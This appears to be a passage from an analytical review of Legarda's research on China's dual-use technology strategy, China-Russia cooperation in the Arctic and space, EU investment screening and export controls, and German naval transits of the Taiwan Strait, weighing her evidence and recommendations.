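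In 2003 China became a partner in Galileo, the EU's planned alternative to the American GPS. Legarda writes that China contributed around 200 million euros. Her source is a September 2003 article in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, so the figure is at most evidence of a pledge. The EU later barred China from the program. China developed its own system, BeiDou, which now competes with GPS and Galileo.

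Ground stations, including those in the Arctic, have helped make BeiDou more accurate. Argentina, Egypt and South Africa have signed agreements to use it, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia have signed deals for military use. China and Russia have also been making BeiDou work better with Russia's system, Glonass. This fits Legarda's general view that China depends on partners most when it enters a field and has gaps to fill, and later uses them mainly to extend its reach.

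Legarda argues that European countries unwittingly gave China access to more advanced dual-use technology, but she identifies no design or component that passed from Galileo to BeiDou. She shows that China took part in Galileo and then succeeded with BeiDou, but not that taking part in Galileo made that success possible. BeiDou's military role is also not unusual. The American military built and still runs GPS, which civilians all over the world rely on.

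### Russia in place of Europe

Until a few years ago, Europe was China's preferred partner in both the Arctic and space. China opened its first Arctic station on Svalbard in 2004 and another in Iceland in 2018. European and Chinese astronauts trained together. Then European governments began to refuse Chinese proposals. Denmark turned down an offer for an abandoned naval base in Greenland in 2016, Finland rejected an attempt to buy an airport in 2018, and Norway blocked a land sale on Svalbard in 2024. In 2023, the European Space Agency dropped its plans to send astronauts to China's space station.

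Legarda argues that Russia has replaced Europe as China's partner in the Arctic and space. Russia has Arctic ports and bases, an aging but experienced space program, and control over access to the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along its Arctic coast. China has the money and technology that Russia needs under Western sanctions. The two countries plan to start building a moon base in the 2030s and have agreed to build a nuclear power plant for it. In 2023 they agreed to set up a joint body to develop the Northern Sea Route, and the body first met in late 2024. Their coast guards also patrolled the Arctic together in 2024.

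Legarda also describes a good deal of Russian distrust of China. Moscow at first opposed China's bid for observer status in the Arctic Council, the forum of Arctic states. In 2021, Russian media reported that the government had kept Chinese shipyards from winning an icebreaker contract for fear of giving away designs. In 2025, the *New York Times* reported on a planning document in which the FSB, Russia's security service, worried that Chinese spies were using mining companies and universities as cover in the Arctic. Russia still does not let China carry out independent military operations in its Arctic waters.

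Legarda argues that the war in Ukraine forced Russia to set some of these fears aside, and the wider relationship supports her view. Legarda and Drinhausen write that trade between the two countries reached a record 245 billion dollars in 2024, and cite a leaked report in which the EU held China responsible for about 80 percent of the evasion of its sanctions on Russia. They also took Xi's visit to Moscow in May 2025 as a sign that American efforts to draw Russia closer to the West had failed.

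The Arctic projects are weaker evidence of a change. Legarda's sources for Chinese money in a Murmansk coal terminal, a port at Arkhangelsk and the Yamal gas project date from 2016 and 2017, well before the full-scale invasion. She says the status of the terminal and the port is unclear. She also mentions annual joint bomber flights near Alaska from 2022 to 2024, but she cites a US Coast Guard press release about the joint patrol, so that claim needs better support. She says a lack of transparency makes it hard to judge how far the announced space programs have progressed.

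Russia has become a more important partner for China than Europe is in both domains, as Legarda argues. But the two countries cooperate most where Russia needs money or a way around sanctions, and little where China would gain Russian designs or freedom to operate in Russian waters. According to Legarda, sanctions and isolation pushed Russia into the arrangement, so an end to the war in Ukraine could weaken it.

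## What Europe should do

Most of Legarda's reports end with advice for the EU and its member states. Since 2018 she has asked for much the same things: screening of Chinese investment, control of sensitive research and exports, and more European spending on technology. She has changed her view on how much help Europe should expect from the United States and how closely it should check joint research with China.

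### The 2018 and 2025 recommendations

In 2018 only 12 EU countries screened foreign investment, and they disagreed on which technologies were sensitive. The EU was finalizing a common system, but governments would be free to ignore the European Commission's advice. Nouwens and Legarda called this "deeply problematic" and wanted a stronger EU mechanism. If governments could not agree on one, a smaller group of countries could align their own rules first and use EU research money to attract others.

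Nouwens and Legarda also wanted the EU and national governments to tighten export controls, publicly block exports of technology that China sought for its military, and coordinate with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These countries would first have to agree on what counts as dual-use. They recommended closer cooperation between governments and companies on cyber defense, and more study of who in the Chinese system is responsible for attacks. They favored continued research cooperation and access for foreign students, but thought the EU should restrict fields it judged too sensitive. Agreements with Chinese partners should settle who could use the data and who would own the patents.

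The rest of their advice was about developing European technology. They proposed that the EU assess what its economies and armed forces would need and plan around that, instead of copying China or the United States. They wanted dedicated funding for dual-use research because existing EU funds were slow and none was specifically for such research. They also suggested tax breaks, large government-led projects like the Apollo program, more technical education from secondary school onward, and exchanges between research centers. They did not say how much money this would take.

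In October 2025, Legarda made four proposals for the Arctic and space:

- **Infrastructure:** The EU should invest more in the European Arctic and in space, using Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund. It should extend its Arctic policy, which concentrates on climate and sustainable development, to projects relevant to defense.
- **Screening:** The EU and its members should vet Chinese investments in the European Arctic, and joint research involving Arctic institutions or the European Space Agency, for security risks.
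- **Governance:** They should agree on what challenge China poses, so that they can defend the existing rules for the Arctic and space and help write new ones.
- **Partners:** They should work with countries such as Britain, Canada and India, and use NATO to monitor China's activities.

The two sets of advice differ most on the role of the United States. In the 2018 advice, it was a partner for export controls. In 2025, Legarda thought full cooperation unlikely and expected Europe to act mostly without American backing, because the Trump administration had become so unpredictable toward its allies. Her proposal to use NATO is somewhat at odds with this expectation, since the alliance decides by consensus and Washington could block a joint response.

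Nouwens and Legarda had suggested that Europe and China might usefully work together on space exploration. Seven years later, Legarda wanted governments to screen joint space projects for the risk of passing on dual-use technology. The change is partly due to the papers' subjects, since the earlier one covered technology in general and the later one covered two areas where she thinks Chinese civilian work has military uses. She did not call for an end to joint research in either area.

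The 2025 proposals are harder to carry out than they look, because Svalbard, Iceland and Greenland are outside the EU and the European Space Agency is a separate organization with its own members. They also rely on the European Defence Fund and the successor to the research fund that Legarda and Nouwens had found too slow.

### The Resilience Audit

*The Europe-China Resilience Audit* (Stec and Legarda, 2024) compares ten EU countries and Britain using 98 indicators covering the economy, security, politics and society. The indicators measure how exposed each country was to Chinese pressure and what it had done about it. The audit defines resilience as the ability to manage risks without harming long-term development. A government can remove a risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else or knowingly accept it.

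Sweden and the Netherlands had done the most, but neither was a complete model. Only the Netherlands and Britain had set up institutions to protect sensitive research. But the Dutch 5G network also had the highest share of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, at 72 percent in 2022, compared with an average of 34 percent. Hungary had strong laws but still sought closer ties with Beijing. Stec and Legarda took this as evidence that laws achieve little without political will.

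Stec and Legarda's advice is mostly about how governments work. They recommended a contact point for China policy in every relevant ministry, training for officials, clear national strategies and a yearly EU review of what each country has done. They also said that when officials consider how China might retaliate against a measure, they should estimate the harm from doing nothing. They warned that cutting ties or imposing "wide bans" would hurt Europe's own interests.

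The audit's facts about individual countries are more useful than its ranking. Each score is relative to the highest in the group, so a high score shows only that a country did well compared with the others. Stec and Legarda published overall scores but not the score for each indicator, so outsiders cannot fully check the grading. They withheld the indicator scores partly because a full list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them.

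### Investment screening

The EU's first screening law, from 2019, let governments and the Commission exchange information and comment on each other's cases, but it did not require any country to screen. When it entered into force that April, 14 member states had no screening system, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

The European Union adopted the law's replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386*, on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16, but most of it applies only from January 17, 2028, and the 2019 law remains in effect until then. Every member state will have to screen foreign investments, and investors will need approval before they take over companies in certain fields, including dual-use and military goods, semiconductors, quantum technology and some AI. The AI category covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks under the EU's AI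 law, and those suitable for space or defense. The new law also covers purchases that foreign owners make through European subsidiaries.

Power semiconductors are on the list, so a Chinese company would need approval to buy a firm like Dynex in the EU. Robotics is not on the list, so the EU rules would cover a sale like Kuka's only on other grounds, for example if the company made listed dual-use goods, though national law can go further. The EU also does not require prior approval for new factories. This matters in Hungary, where Stec and Legarda found that recent Chinese investment had gone mostly into batteries and electric vehicles.

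Nouwens and Legarda have gotten part of what they wanted. All EU countries must screen foreign investment, but each still makes its own decisions. A government must give "due consideration" to objections from the Commission and other member states, and explain in writing if it disagrees. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain.

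Supporters of EU control can argue that, in the single market, a company in one country may supply defense firms in another, and an investor can enter through whichever country has the weakest checks. The country that approves the sale gets the jobs and tax revenue, but its neighbors share the risk. If its government wants Chinese money, as Hungary's did, a written objection from Brussels may not stop the sale.

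There are also good reasons to leave the decision with national governments. The EU treaties make them solely responsible for national security, and they have the intelligence services and answer to voters. Chinese retaliation would hurt some of them much more than others. According to the audit, Germany sent 6.96 percent of its exports to China and Lithuania sent 0.62 percent. Moving the whole decision to Brussels could stop a cautious country from refusing an investment that the Commission would accept.

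The argument for an EU veto is strongest when an investment threatens several countries at once. In those cases, the new law only requires a government to explain its decision, and nobody will know whether that requirement changes decisions until some time after January 2028.

### Export controls and joint research

In May 2021 the EU replaced the export rules that Nouwens and Legarda had criticized. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the new regulation was meant to keep up with technology, give more weight to security and human rights, and make how member states apply the rules more uniform. It is still in force, and national authorities still issue export licenses.

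Nouwens and Legarda complained that the EU's list of controlled goods was out of date. The Commission published an update on November 14, 2025. It included items that EU governments supported but the international export-control groups had not agreed on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a trade software company, gives November 19, 2026 as the publication date of another update, which adds equipment for making semiconductors.

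Countries can also keep their own control lists. In July 2026 the Commission published these lists together, which lets other member states require licenses for the same goods (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). The arrangement resembles the 2018 idea for investment screening, in which willing countries would move first and others could join them.

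The export rules may change again. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a full evaluation of them, and its public consultation was due to close on October 15. According to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs (*EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*), officials are also asking whether the rules unnecessarily burden legitimate trade and whether they have promoted international research.

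The main reason to restrict exports and joint research is that Europe cannot take back knowledge once it has shared it. A European scientist may be unable to tell whether a Chinese partner will pass results to the PLA, and China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the partner to do so. Europe loses the benefits of any project it refuses, but the PLA could use a design from a joint project for decades.

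But restrictions do immediate harm, and their benefits are uncertain. Exporters lose sales to competitors elsewhere, and European researchers lose access to Chinese laboratories, some of which now lead their fields. China can also retaliate. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses for exports of some gallium and germanium products, in response to restrictions aimed at its semiconductor industry. MERICS's *China Security and Risk Tracker 02/2024* (2024) cites trade data showing that the Netherlands, the United States and Japan were no longer importing unwrought gallium or germanium from China.

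Both arguments support narrow restrictions, which Legarda also favors. Deciding where they should apply is hard because some research, such as the Arctic sound surveys, is useful to both scientists and navies. A list of sensitive fields will therefore not settle every case. Neither the 2018 nor the 2025 recommendations include an estimate of what stricter controls would cost European science or industry.

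### European warships in Asia

China claims most of the South China Sea, although an international tribunal rejected the claim in 2016. China's coast guard has repeatedly tried to block supplies to Philippine marines on an old warship that the Philippines grounded on a disputed shoal in 1999. In *Troubled waters in the South China Sea*, published in November 2023, Legarda wrote that more than 20 years of talks between China and its Southeast Asian neighbors on a code of conduct had made effectively no progress. She suggested that the neighbors start negotiating boundaries among themselves. In her view, Europe should publicly criticize China's actions and increase its own presence in the region.

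By July 2024, Chinese coast guards armed with knives had boarded Philippine boats. In that month's MERICS tracker, Legarda and five colleagues conceded that Europe's military contribution would remain limited. They advised European governments to make their red lines clearer and state the consequences if China crossed them, but did not say what those should be.

On September 13, 2024, the German frigate Baden-Württemberg and a supply ship sailed through the Taiwan Strait, the first German navy ships to do so in more than 20 years. On its previous deployment to the region, in 2021, Germany avoided the strait and asked to visit Shanghai, but China refused. Legarda had earlier complained that German policy in the region lacked ambition. In *The German Navy Wades into the Waters of the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a column for Internationale Politik Quarterly, she called the passage a big step forward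 and wanted later deployments to repeat it when "operationally necessary".

Her legal argument is sound, although China says foreign warships need its permission to use the strait. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has joined, territorial waters extend only 12 nautical miles from the coast. By Legarda's figures, the strait is about 70 miles wide at its narrowest, which leaves a corridor of about 46 miles where ships have the same freedom of navigation as on the high seas.

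She also argued that regular passages would help deter China from attacking Taiwan, protect trade routes that Europe needs and train the German navy to work with partners. *German turns to the Indo-Pacific* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, connects the region more directly to Europe's defense by tying Germany's interests there to deterring Russia, which China has supported during the war in Ukraine. A policy brief from the Berlin research institute DGAP argues that caution over Taiwan is no longer defensible and that large EU countries should coordinate their military signals and sanctions.

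In The Diplomat's *Germany Indo-Pacific Deployment*, Fred Sengers argues that sending a handful of ships every two years will not help countries in the region, and that Europe should instead help them reduce their economic dependence on China. European navies also have to watch Russia, and ships sent to the Pacific are unavailable for patrols in the Baltic. Legarda acknowledged the competing demands in 2025, when she wrote that monitoring the Arctic and space would have to run alongside work on Europe's eastern flank and in the Indo-Pacific.

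American policy has also made European plans for Taiwan less certain. After Trump met Xi in May 2026, Washington put a $14 billion arms deal with Taiwan under review. Insisa (2026), in *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2026*, writes that this raises questions about whether Europeans can sustain their quiet security work with the island.

The passages make most sense as a way to uphold the law, because even an occasional passage shows that Germany rejects China's claim. There is much less evidence that they deter China, which became more aggressive toward the Philippines in 2024 even though the United States had explicitly promised to defend the country. If China attacked Taiwan, European sanctions would probably worry Beijing more than two German ships, and Europe could impose them more easily if it relied less on Chinese supplies.
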